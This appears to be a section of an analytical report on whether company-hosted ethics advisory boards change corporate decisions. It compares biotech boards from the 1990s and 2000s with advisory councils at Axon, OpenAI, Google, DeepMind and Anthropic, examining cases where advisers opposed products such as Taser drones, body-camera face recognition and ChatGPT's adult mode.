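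If these forums co-opt their critics, advisers should become milder the longer they serve, and groups inside a dialogue should campaign less against the host than similar groups outside it. Researchers could compare what the same people published before and after joining. They would have to allow for companies choosing mild people in the first place, and for advisers who changed their minds because they learned something. The nine advisers who left Axon over its Taser drone count against a strong version of this prediction, since years of access had not silenced them.

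If framing is the main problem, we would expect even sincere and influential forums to recommend many safeguards but very rarely recommend stopping. People who reject the product would either not be invited, or would attend but have their views left out of the report.

On any of these accounts, companies should accept advice that barely affects their business and resist advice that would hurt it. The favourable view predicts some of this too, because no company will agree to everything. The most informative cases are therefore those in which following the advice would do the business serious harm. The critical view is wrong about hosts that regularly follow the advice even then. If hosts usually overrule the advisers or dissolve the board instead, supporters of hosted forums will have to explain why, and bad luck won't be a sufficient explanation.

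### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that advisers improve details, but they disagree about whether advice ever leads a company to adopt a less profitable plan.

One test of these forums is whether participants can question the product itself. An advisory board that may recommend cancellation passes even if it never does so, but a board whose members all accepted the product before they joined probably fails, even if it may discuss anything.

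Participants in a consultation usually have no way to find out whether their answers affected the product. A company can truthfully report that thousands of people took part even if nobody who works on the product reads the results. Critics want to be able to trace what participants said to a particular rule or feature, and to see which requests the company turned down.

A hosted forum could do well on everything else and still cause harm if legislators treated it as a reason to delay public rules. Companies have other ways of resisting regulation. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 249 cases that fit patterns of industry capture in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, and claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. This doesn't show that ethics boards help companies resist regulation, because a company can host a forum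 and lobby against a law without the forum helping the lobbying. Experiments can test part of the connection by telling only some participants about a company's ethics work, then comparing how much regulation each group wants.

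## Ethics boards at biotech companies

Some ethics boards at biotech and drug companies have ended, so former members can look back on what the boards achieved. The fullest account is Brian's dissertation, which compares boards at SmithKline Beecham, Advanced Cell Technology and Eli Lilly through interviews with their members, company staff and outside observers. The companies gave her almost no documents, though one board's chair read her the minutes of a single meeting. Nobody then working at Advanced Cell Technology would speak to her. Her evidence is therefore mostly the memories of advisers and the executives who recruited them, and both groups had reasons to believe the boards had mattered.

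### SmithKline Beecham's private seminar

George Poste, vice-president of research at SmithKline Beecham, set up its Ethics and Public Policy Board in the mid-1990s, when the company was investing heavily in genetics. He thought public argument about science had become too polarised and wanted somewhere to discuss what companies, governments and universities each owed to society. A scientist, a guest or a member gave a talk, and the members then argued about it with Poste and his colleagues. The board did not review research projects or try to agree on recommendations, and one member told Brian that it had "no purpose" and was really a "high powered seminar".

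The ten members, all white, middle-aged men, included the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the bioethicist John Harris and David Weatherall, an expert on inherited blood disorders. They met three times a year for two days, alternating between the United States and Britain. The company flew them business class and paid them a fee that none of them would disclose. One member later thought it might have been better to refuse the money, because people could discount his support for genetic testing on account of it.

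Members could challenge the scientists who came to meetings, but they knew only what the company chose to tell them. One member was confident that they did not hear about commercially important research. A dispute over patents suggests how much this limited them. In the late 1990s SmithKline Beecham aggressively enforced its patent rights over the genetic test for haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body handles iron badly. Testing became more expensive, and by one estimate the patents reduced the number of laboratories offering the test by 30%. The board discussed patents in general. Some members wanted to narrow them, and the company stressed how much money research needs. But none of the members Brian interviewed could remember discussing the haemochromatosis test, so the company apparently never asked the board about it.

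The board's clearest recorded effect is indirect. In 1999 Poste published a policy paper on biobanks (stores of human tissue and its associated data), which members of the House of Lords later quoted. He wrote it while the board still met, so its discussions may have shaped his argument, but he was the only named author. The company also decided not to develop genetic tests for conditions that had no decent treatment. An ethics board might recommend such restraint, but Brian could not establish whether this one influenced the decision.

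SmithKline Beecham never publicised the board, even when members suggested that it should. This counts against the simplest version of the critical view, that a company recruits famous names in order to announce them. However, a company can also benefit from a board it does not publicise. One member believed that the main benefit to the company was that people "of some standing" came to understand its thinking and could then reflect it in their own writing and teaching. By this member's account, the company and the board members educated each other, so the board only half fits Arnstein's description of a rubber-stamp committee.

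### Geron's board and the timing of its advice

Five members of Geron's board published its recommendation in the March 1999 issue of the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. In *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues (1999) agreed unanimously that scientists could conduct such research ethically, and they discussed the conditions that would make it ethical. The reference site Counterbalance lists a symposium on stem cell research in the same issue. Publication let other bioethicists test the Geron advisers' reasoning, whereas nobody outside SmithKline Beecham could test the reasoning of its board.

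Eaton and colleagues report that Thomas Okarma, who ran Geron's stem cell programme, set up the company's ethics board in 1998, when Geron was already funding the research. Michael West, who worked at Geron until 1998, told senators that he had first approached a University of Wisconsin foundation about sponsoring the work in 1995, according to the U.S. Senate's *Stem Cells, 2001* (2002). Accounts of the board's origin conflict. West told Brian that he had started arranging it after meetings with theologians in 1994, but others credit Okarma, who approached ethicists in 1997. In November 1998 Geron announced that university teams it supported had grown the cells. West recalled that the company put the board's guidelines online on the day the scientific papers appeared. He had left by then, so his account is second-hand, but it suggests that the advisers had met before the announcement.

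Geron therefore seems to have consulted its ethics board after deciding to pay for the research but before the results became public. At that stage, advisers could still influence how scientists obtained embryos and what they did with the cells, but they were in a poor position to influence whether Geron entered the field.

Their unanimity is also hard to interpret. Americans disagreed deeply about destroying embryos, so five people chosen at random would probably not have agreed. The members may have persuaded one another, or Geron may have invited people who already thought the research was acceptable in principle.

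### Advanced Cell Technology's watchdog board

At Advanced Cell Technology, agreement of this kind was a condition of joining. West had left Geron to become chief executive of the company, then a small start-up. In November 1998 it announced that it had made a hybrid cell from human and cow material, and President Clinton asked the national bioethics commission to look into it. West recruited an ethics board soon afterwards, but denied that the outcry was the reason.

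The chair was Ronald Green, a Dartmouth ethicist who later worried publicly about the effect of corporate money on his field. The other members over the years included philosophers, biologists, a fertility doctor and, at first, a community representative. According to Brian, all of them had to accept research on embryonic stem cells in principle. One member compared this to a transplant board, which could hardly include someone who opposed all transplants. The comparison is reasonable if the board's job is to improve research that society has already accepted, but it is less convincing for embryo research in 2000, when people were still arguing about whether to do it at all.

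Money was a smaller problem than the members' critics assumed. The board adopted the government's rate of $200 a day plus travel. Several members declined the fee, and the company was often late in paying even the travel expenses. One member said that anyone who could be bought for that amount was "pretty cheap". The members' main bias, as some of them acknowledged, was that they wanted the research to succeed.

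West says that he wanted to give the board a veto but that a lawyer told him it would breach the company's duty to its shareholders. (The lawyer may have been describing the usual arrangement rather than the only legal one, since Delaware, for example, allows binding advice.) He settled on what he called the "power of the pen". Members could see everything the company was doing, write about any of it except confidential scientific data, and denounce the company in a newspaper if they disagreed with it. This was a serious threat to a start-up that depended on investors' confidence, as long as the members knew enough to have something to write about.

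The board's best-documented work was a consent procedure for women who donated eggs for cloning research. The company's lawyers objected that federal rules on human research did not bind a private company, and wanted donors to waive any claim to commercial benefits. The members fought for the federal standard, which prohibits such waivers. West told Brian that the company had held up its research for 18 months while the board worked on the procedure, and that colleagues thought he was being silly.

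If this is right, the board's advice delayed the company considerably, as should sometimes happen if the favourable view of hosted forums is correct. But a long delay is hard to reconcile with the dates. The board first met on 28 August 2000, and the company announced its first cloned human embryo in November 2001, only 15 months later. Either the delay started while members were still working informally, or West remembered it as longer than it was. The board affected how the company obtained eggs and when it used them, but the cloning went ahead.

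### Glenn McGee's resignation

One member, the University of Pennsylvania bioethicist Glenn McGee, made his objections public. He joined the board in August 1999 and wrote a resignation letter dated 30 October 2000, which he posted online the following July. On 1 August 2001 he explained his resignation to a Senate subcommittee. He complained that companies were not sharing all the ethically relevant information with their boards or the public, and he thought they were pursuing patents excessively. His main example was the cloning of a gaur, an endangered Asian ox, which he had learned about the day after the news embargo lifted.

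The remaining members were angry and pointed out that McGee had never attended a meeting. West apologised to McGee. West said it had not occurred to him that cloning an endangered animal would be an urgent matter for the board, but that failing to discuss it with every member "was wrong". Green, as chair, had known about the programme. Brian adds that the cloning paper came out before the board first met. This weakens the charge of deliberate concealment against West. But McGee had been a member for a year before that first meeting, so the company also has to answer for having advisers for a year without convening them.

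McGee's more general argument has lasted better than the quarrel over the gaur. He told the senators that his concern was not that companies buy ethicists, which distinguishes him from critics such as Elliott. He thought the job itself had changed. A government ethics board investigates and publishes, but company boards were drifting into lobbying and public relations. When their members published papers or statements on a company's behalf, they also protected it from criticism, because other ethicists were uncomfortable attacking their colleagues. For a company board to work, he testified in the U.S. Senate hearing, it would have to:

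- stir up public debate, name its members, and hold open meetings that it announces well in advance;
- discuss the company's research with other bioethicists before the work begins;
- insist on full knowledge of what the company does, including any experiment that might attract ethical scrutiny;
- be open about its members' affiliations, responsibilities, expertise and partisanship;
- have full funding;
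- speak only about issues on which it has written or debated.

He called ethics boards the best form of self-regulation that industry had offered, and expected them to prove insufficient.

The other members published their defence in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2002. They answered accusations about fees, secrecy and ignored advice, and said they were very satisfied with their relationship with the company. As an example of their influence, they described a scientist who asked for their advice about a project involving "one of his most vigorous cell lines" and changed the project after hearing it. This is more specific than anything on record from SmithKline Beecham. Still, the members were defending their own reputations, and nobody outside the company could check what the scientist would have done without them.

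Later events partly supported McGee's worry about lobbying. In December 2001 Green testified to the Senate in defence of cloning embryos for their stem cells, and said that the board had endorsed the company's research. He and his colleagues had believed in the research before they joined, so the company hadn't bought this opinion, but it benefited from having an ethics board express it. When Green appeared before the Senate again in 2006, Senator Arlen Specter challenged him over a newspaper quotation implying that the company had obtained stem cells without harming an embryo, when the experiment had destroyed 16. Green said that the newspaper had taken his words out of context. Some members concluded that the board should have checked the company's press statements. Doing so might have prevented misleading claims, but it would have involved the advisers even more in the company's publicity.

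McGee's condition about full knowledge turned out to matter most. In the early years, scientists brought ideas to the board before starting a study. By the time of Brian's interviews, members typically received a manuscript that was already in press or about to go to a journal. One member said that the science was usually "a fait accompli" when they heard of it. That member didn't think any of these studies had raised an ethical problem, but admitted that the board would have been too late to address one. The board had some influence when it saw plans and very little when it saw results, which fits the argument from timing. Timing may not explain the whole difference, however, because by the later period West had left and the company was short of money.

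### Dependence on one executive

Brian highlights West's departure as the explanation. She found that at both SmithKline Beecham and Advanced Cell Technology, a single senior executive had conceived the board and given it whatever influence it had. After West left Advanced Cell Technology, his board lost touch with the company's decisions. Poste left when SmithKline Beecham became part of GlaxoSmithKline, and his board disbanded. GlaxoSmithKline started another a few years later with different members and its chief medical officer as chair, but those meetings also stopped when he retired.

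The board depended on Poste, who chose the topics, ran the meetings and carried information in both directions. Few other executives took part. One board member did not think the other executives were waiting for the board's comments, and believed that Poste "really did this for his own interest". A board like this has no budget or vote of its own, and its advice doesn't have to reach anyone but its patron before a decision is made. When the patron leaves, his successor can sideline the board without abolishing it, by no longer giving it information.

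Other explanations are possible, since a merger disrupts every committee and Advanced Cell Technology sometimes could not afford to hold a meeting. William Caldwell, a later chief executive of the company, and Robert Lanza, its chief scientist, refused to take part in Brian's research, so it does not include their reasons for using the board less. But even if the boards' dependence on one person was only part of the cause, it should worry supporters of hosted forums. The advice has to reach someone who can change the product, and at these companies that person might leave at any time.

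### Eli Lilly's internal committee

Brian's finding about the single executive does not apply to Eli Lilly, whose committee worked more like an ordinary department. The committee grew out of a scandal in 1996, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Lilly was recruiting homeless people for early drug trials. The twelve men its reporters interviewed were all homeless, and all admitted drinking heavily immediately before and after the trials. Lilly hired four outside ethicists to investigate. They concluded that there was no ethical justification for excluding homeless people altogether, and they suggested offering participants job training and help with addiction and mental health. Lilly did not follow those suggestions, but it invited two of the four, Tom Beauchamp and Robert Levine, to advise the Bioethics Committee it set up in 1999.

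Most of the other members were senior Lilly staff in areas such as research, law and patient safety, who served alongside their usual jobs. The two outsiders worked as consultants and attended about four times a year. The committee advised research teams that asked for help. As insiders, most members could see confidential information that an outside panel might never get, and they knew which changes were practical. But they also had careers at the company. Even Beauchamp, who didn't, described himself as both "purely objective" and "biased to think favorably of the company".

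By 2008 the committee was meeting irregularly and its early enthusiasm had faded. Tim Garnett, who became chief medical officer that year and inherited the chair, decided he could not give it enough time. He asked Don Therasse, the head of patient safety, to take over, and Therasse hired a full-time bioethicist, Luann Van Campen. She sorted requests by difficulty. She and Therasse answered the simple ones, the committee's staff members discussed broader ones at a monthly meeting, and the hardest were kept for quarterly meetings with the outsiders. The committee outlasted the change of leadership, but its revival depended on a senior manager who had time for it.

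Its most substantial recorded effect was a set of principles that Lilly follows when it designs and runs clinical trials. Beauchamp helped an earlier chief medical officer write them, at a time when Lilly's trials took place in more than 50 countries. There is much less evidence about individual cases. Lilly sent a follow-up survey to 18 people who had asked for advice, and the five who replied all said that they had acted on it. People who ignored the advice may have been less likely to reply.

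In exchange for its secure position, the committee had a narrow remit. It dealt with research but not marketing, which Beauchamp regretted because, he said, "most of the ethical conflicts are about marketing". When the committee was almost ten years old, Lilly received what was then the largest criminal fine in American history, for promoting its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa for unapproved uses. This was not the committee's failure, since it wasn't allowed to discuss marketing. But an outsider reassured by Lilly's ethics committee would have had no way of knowing that it had no authority over marketing, where much of the trouble was.

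### What companies report about themselves

Three boards cannot show how the industry as a whole behaves. The main attempt at a wider view came from Mackie, Taylor and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry*, who conducted more than 100 interviews with managers and executives at 13 companies. They grouped what the companies did into five approaches:

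| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical leadership | A founder who sets the tone at Millennium Pharmaceuticals; a bioethics director at Novo Nordisk |
| Outside expertise | A consultant who urged Sciona, a start-up, to rethink selling genetic tests directly to consumers |
| Internal measures | Anonymous helplines; film screenings followed by debates; ethics in staff appraisals |
| Engagement with outsiders | Animal welfare activists touring Novo Nordisk's laboratories |
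| Evaluation and reporting | Internal auditors who check how well Novo Nordisk's departments meet their ethical duties |

Outside advisory boards were the main method at only two of the 13 companies. Perhaps the most interesting case, at TGN Biotech, involved no board. The company wanted to build a farm for genetically modified pigs and held an information night for the people who lived nearby. Interviewees said the company was committed to finding another site if the residents did not want the farm. By this account, the residents could have kept the farm out of their area, though they could not have stopped the product. That is more power than any of Brian's boards had.

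The study was supposed to measure how well each method worked, but couldn't because too few of the companies had evaluated their own efforts. Mackie and colleagues also chose companies that were already doing something interesting about ethics, so these 13 probably show the industry at its best. Six others declined to take part, and each of the 13 approved its own case study before publication. Managers may also say what they think an interviewer wants to hear. The researchers replied that they were describing arrangements, not opinions, and that they usually had documents and more than one witness. This is a good answer on whether a company has an ethics board, but not on whether the board ever changed the managers' minds.

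Boyd and Rogers (2006), in *Industry and Bioethics*, objected that some of the researchers had links to companies in the study, and that some of those companies had funded them after the study ended. The researchers replied (Mackie, Taylor and colleagues, *Authors' Reply*, 2006) that most of the study's funding was public and that nobody had worked on the case study of a company they had ties to. They invited their critics to repeat the work.

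Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed both biotech companies and the ethicists who advised them, and Brian reviews the results. Ten of the eleven companies that answered said they had incorporated ethicists' advice into company policy. A third of the 21 ethicists who answered did not know how companies had used their advice, if at all, yet on average the ethicists rated their own usefulness at eight out of ten. Frankel was a paid adviser to the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, and he told Brian he didn't know what it did with his group's advice either. The samples are tiny, but advisers who never learn what became of their advice can't judge its effect well, and the companies, which do know, have an interest in giving a flattering answer.

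Later research has been slow to fill the gap. *Ethical decision-making in biopharmaceutical research and development* (2020) overlooked Brian's work and still described the 13-company survey as the only research into decision making in the industry. Novas (2006), in *What Is the Bioscience Industry Doing to Address the Ethical Issues It Faces?*, had suggested a better method, in which executives would let researchers watch what happens in their boardrooms. Brian's access a few years later was more limited, and her interview with Lilly's chief medical officer lasted 15 minutes.

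## What AI companies did when their advisers said no

The biotech boards rarely told a company to stop, so their history is a poor guide to what happens when advisers do. Advisers to two AI companies have done so in three cases. Axon's board opposed face recognition on body cameras in 2019 and Taser-armed drones in 2022, and OpenAI's well-being council opposed erotic chats in January 2026. Each time, the company held the product back within a few months.

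A company that drops a product after advice may have done so for some other reason, so this apparently good record may not be the advisers' doing. To credit them, we would have to know what the company would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Outsiders can check the order of events, what the company stood to lose, who else was objecting, and whether executives had already started to change their minds. Headlines about advisers stopping a product tend to imply two claims that are worth separating: that the advice was sufficient to stop the product by itself, and that it was necessary, meaning that the product would have gone ahead without it.

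### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotic chats

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, with eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI said that the members it had already consulted about parental controls helped it choose which controls to build first, and that their comments changed the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. The council met in person the week before the announcement to review the company's current work. Its job included helping to define healthy interactions with AI "for all ages", and few products seem closer to that remit than a chatbot that has sexual conversations with its users.

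Hours after the council's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He hadn't warned his employees, and the timing frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's account of the council's first meeting does not mention erotica. Either the members heard about the plan there and had about a week to respond, or the company promised the product to the public before asking them.

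In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, by then called "Adult Mode", and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had told them it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

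The worry about minors was, if anything, too mild. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software rather than check their identity documents, and at one point the software was classing about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would let in roughly 12 million of them without any effort on their part. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Both points may be true, but an error rate of 1 percent would still let in about a million minors.

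In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first carry out long-term research on "sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had also discussed scrapping the project altogether.

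### How much credit the council can claim

By March, OpenAI had reasons besides the council's objections to reconsider the feature. Some investors were asking why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Employees doubted that the feature had much to do with the company's mission. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and were now struggling to make them produce it reliably. When they trained them on sexual material, the models also described incest and bestiality, which was hard to filter out. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them for investors among the main risks to its business. It was also already cutting back on consumer products and had just closed Sora, its video app. The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive.

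The council's advice clearly wasn't enough to stop the feature on its own, since OpenAI heard a unanimous objection in January and kept working on it for about two more months. It is less clear whether the advice was necessary. The January meeting can't have caused the first delay, because the original December launch date had already passed. The lawsuits and the age checks might have stopped the feature even without the council.

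The best evidence that the council influenced OpenAI is that the company said it was waiting for long-term research on emotional attachment. Attachment was the council's first objection, and an executive worried only about investors or age checks would not need that research. However, employees had separately warned about compulsive use and about erotic chats displacing real relationships, so the company could have got the idea from its own staff. Waiting for research is also a less embarrassing reason to give in public than a poor return on investment.

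The council may have had more effect through the press than through the meeting. The Wall Street Journal published its account of the January briefing after OpenAI postponed the feature in early March but before the company decided to shelve it. Investors worried about OpenAI's reputation could now read that its own advisers were talking about suicide. OpenAI had promised to share what came out of the council's work, but the public learned of this advice from a newspaper. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, mentions the council only as a partner in a feature that alerts a trusted contact when a user may need support. It does not mention that the same advisers had unanimously opposed one of the company's planned products about a month earlier.

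The council probably made an already troubled product somewhat harder to launch, which is useful but much weaker than a veto. The underlying disagreement remains. Altman had defended the plan by writing that OpenAI was not the "elected moral police of the world" and should treat adults like adults. Researchers could find out how many users become dependent on erotic chats, but that wouldn't settle how much dependence a company may risk in some users for the sake of other users' freedom, or whether the company is the right party to decide.

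Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* includes Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford among the eight original members, but OpenAI's own page did not list them in June 2026. OpenAI gives no reason on the page, and it would be a mistake to infer a protest from their absence.

### Axon's narrow promise on face recognition

Axon's board is easier to study because its members published reports. It started in April 2018 with eight members from fields including computer science, policing and privacy (Segarra, 2018), and had eleven by the following summer. The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) is unusually frank about how the arrangement worked. Members could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the money or gave it to charity. At first,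 Axon's staff spent so much of the meetings presenting products that little time was left for argument, and members once learned of a product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it. After they complained, Axon sent briefings in advance and set meeting dates with its development schedule in mind.

The members also signed confidentiality agreements, which had put off some of the civil rights advocates whom Axon invited. They could talk about a product once Axon had made it public, but if Axon never brought it to production, the details stayed secret. The board thought this a reasonable condition for getting candid answers from engineers. As a result, outsiders are least likely to hear about the successes that supporters of early advice would most like to count, in which a company drops a product before production. The members wrote that their discussions appeared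 to have changed which products Axon developed, but they may never have been free to describe their biggest achievement.

The best-known advice from Axon's advisory board concerned face matching, in which software compares a face with a database to identify the person. In June 2019 the board judged it too unreliable for body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, replied that the company would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", in a statement quoted by Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. News reports described this as Axon accepting the advice, which was partly true. The board had asked Axon not to develop the technology, but Smith promised only not to sell it, and his promise covered only body cameras and had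 no fixed duration.

Even the narrower promise required little sacrifice from Axon. Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reports that Smith told investors in August 2018 that the technology was not yet accurate enough for body cameras. The board had met by then, so its members may have influenced him, but he was publicly sceptical ten months before they published their advice. Axon told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. When Axon made the promise, California's lower house had just passed a bill to ban face recognition on police body cameras, and Massachusetts was considering its own restrictions, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*.

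So the advice was probably not necessary to keep face recognition off Axon's cameras in 2019. It had a clearer effect outside the company. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that sponsored the Californian bill, immediately cited Axon's decision as a warning that legislators should heed. But the ACLU considered face surveillance incompatible with body cameras "regardless of its accuracy", whereas the board had left open whether better technology might one day make it acceptable. The ACLU's objection therefore would not weaken as the software improved, as one based on error rates would.

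### The Taser drone

In 2022 the board opposed a Taser drone that Axon's chief executive wanted, called Project ION. The members had spent more than a year on the project. The version they considered was a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. They worked out safeguards with the company: Axon should never release a drone whose weapon operated autonomously, officers should have to try to calm the situation first, and a police force should need its legislature's permission.

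The majority voted against the pilot anyway. According to the Policing Project's summary of their later report, they accepted that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards. But police had already misused Tasers against children, elderly people and people under restraint, and a research review the board had commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. The majority's main reason was that some police forces don't enforce their own rules, so rules for the drone would not be enough. Axon could not fix that by changing the design, so it had to either drop the pilot or overrule its board.

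A few weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to be stationed in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras. This was about a week after a gunman murdered children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The members had not considered such a move possible, and the board had never evaluated that use. Barry Friedman, its chair, said that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Nine of the twelve members resigned. By 6 June, Axon had paused the project and said it had only meant "to initiate a conversation", as Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported.

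The board's vote was plainly not enough, since Axon responded to a no on a small pilot by announcing something much larger. The resignations and public outcry that followed worked within days, but they overlapped, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. EFF (2022) thanked the people who had complained on social media and the members who had resigned. (One of those members was an EFF lawyer, who had served in a personal capacity.) The advisers' departure was news and made the outcry harder to dismiss as uninformed. Advanced Cell Technology's advisers had held the same "power of the pen", but in using it, Axon's members gave up the access that had made them well informed.

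The pause also did not end Axon's interest in armed drones. In January 2023 the Policing Project noted that the company was still promoting them at its own conference. Later that year The Markup reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase doesn't show that Axon will arm its drones, but we would not expect it from a company whose advisers had talked it out of the idea.

### Axon's return to face recognition

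In December 2025, six and a half years after Smith's "at this time" statement, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could compare faces with two watch lists. One listed 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and the other listed 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. About 50 officers took part, in daylight only. They received no alerts during the trial, and police staff studied the possible matches afterwards, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

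Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, presents the trial as a continuation of the 2019 decision. He writes that "we said no" in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that Axon then continued its laboratory research. His post does not mention the ethics board. Smith credits the company with the 2019 decision, while journalists have usually credited the board, so there is little agreement even about the case that advisers are supposed to have won.

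The board's conditions from 2019 are a better test of the trial than anyone's account of who deserves the credit.

| What the board wanted in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, and equal performance across races and other groups | Smith calls the technology "significantly more accurate"; Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still affect accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
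| Evidence of benefits before anyone discusses adoption | Axon describes the trial as research to find out whether the benefits are real |
| An open, democratic decision with public input | The city's police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 without objecting; police sent the province's privacy commissioner their assessment on the day they announced the trial |
| Limits that stop customers from misusing the product | Each police force draws up its own watch list; a person must review every possible match |

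Three points make the table less damning. In 2019 the board considered matching faces against a "most wanted" list, as one of three potentially less controversial uses, and reached no verdict. It worried that most open warrants in the United States concern minor offences, but Edmonton limited its warrant list to serious ones. A trial in which officers receive no alerts is also a fairly cautious way to collect evidence.

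The weakness of the board's advice was that it rested on the technology's reliability, so Axon could resume once Axon itself considered the technology reliable. By then, the people who had set the condition had left. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations and that neither police nor vendors should make this decision alone. Smith writes that the company is proceeding "with insights from" a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which leaves open whether the council supported the trial, opposed it or was split.

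The Edmonton police answer to a regulator and a commission that Axon did not appoint and cannot dissolve. The police argued that they had to submit a privacy assessment but didn't need approval before starting the trial. Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner, disagreed and said that the law made no exception for pilots, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. By April 2026 it was public that Corsight AI had supplied the matching software and that a fault had stopped the matching for a week. The chair of the police commission expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

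### Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers

Google's employees objected to one of its advisers before the advisers had given any advice. The company announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, with eight outside members who were to meet four times that year. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google ended the council and said it was "going back to the drawing board".

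Google's employees and management disagreed about who should be on its ethics council. Some thought the council should include the views of American conservatives, who are a large part of the public. Others thought that people whose rights James opposed should not have to see the company treat her as an authority on ethics. Google could have removed her, kept her, or let the members help choose their colleagues, as Axon's board later did, but it dissolved the council instead. Employees forced a change in about a week, which none of the advisers discussed here managed without resigning. However, the employees were trying to change the council's membership, not a product.

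DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, by contrast let the reviewers of its health unit finish some work. The unit, DeepMind Health, ran Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff in Britain to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. In 2016 it set up a panel of Independent Reviewers, led by former member of parliament Julian Huppert, with a budget to commission its own investigations. The panel paid for an outside security audit and published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second report, the panel warned that the unit could gain excessive monopoly power over health data systems, and pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google.

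In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind had promised never to link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services, and privacy campaigners saw the move as a betrayal. DeepMind said that the hospitals would keep control of their data. It also said that the panel had suited a British unit but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global one. The panel ended, and no equivalent body with a public annual report took over its work at Google.

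DeepMind's reviewers had asked about its relationship with Google, and Google then moved the unit they reviewed, which changed that relationship and ended their panel. Companies reorganise often, and this move had obvious commercial reasons, so Google need not have wanted to silence the reviewers. SmithKline Beecham's board had also ended because of a change inside the company, when its patron left. Because DeepMind's reviewers had published their warnings, anyone could still compare them with what happened next.

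### Anthropic's council on national security

Some councils have a different purpose, and we shouldn't expect them to say no very often. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, and former senior officials in defence, intelligence and nuclear security. Anthropic wanted them to help it find and develop uses of AI for the American government and its allies, in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and to advise on standards for such work.

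This isn't deceptive, because Anthropic stated the purpose openly. People who have run intelligence agencies will know which uses are practical, and they may well object to some as unreliable or illegal. A member could tell the company, for example, that a model makes too many mistakes to summarise intercepted messages, and the company would be foolish to ignore that. But the council assumes that Anthropic should work with security agencies and looks for good ways to do it. Someone who thinks an AI company shouldn't do such work at all would have to object elsewhere.

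The difference matters when people count advisory bodies as evidence of restraint. OpenAI asked its council what healthy use of AI looks like, which gave the members grounds to oppose a product. If Anthropic's council never opposes a product, that will be weak evidence that its members are timid or that the products are harmless, because Anthropic mainly asked them to do other things.

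## Company dialogues over genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food reached British supermarkets in 1996. Many of its opponents wanted farmers and food companies to do without it rather than make it safer. A company that invited these opponents to talk therefore had to decide whether to discuss only how to sell the food, or also whether to sell it.

### Unilever's Contact Group

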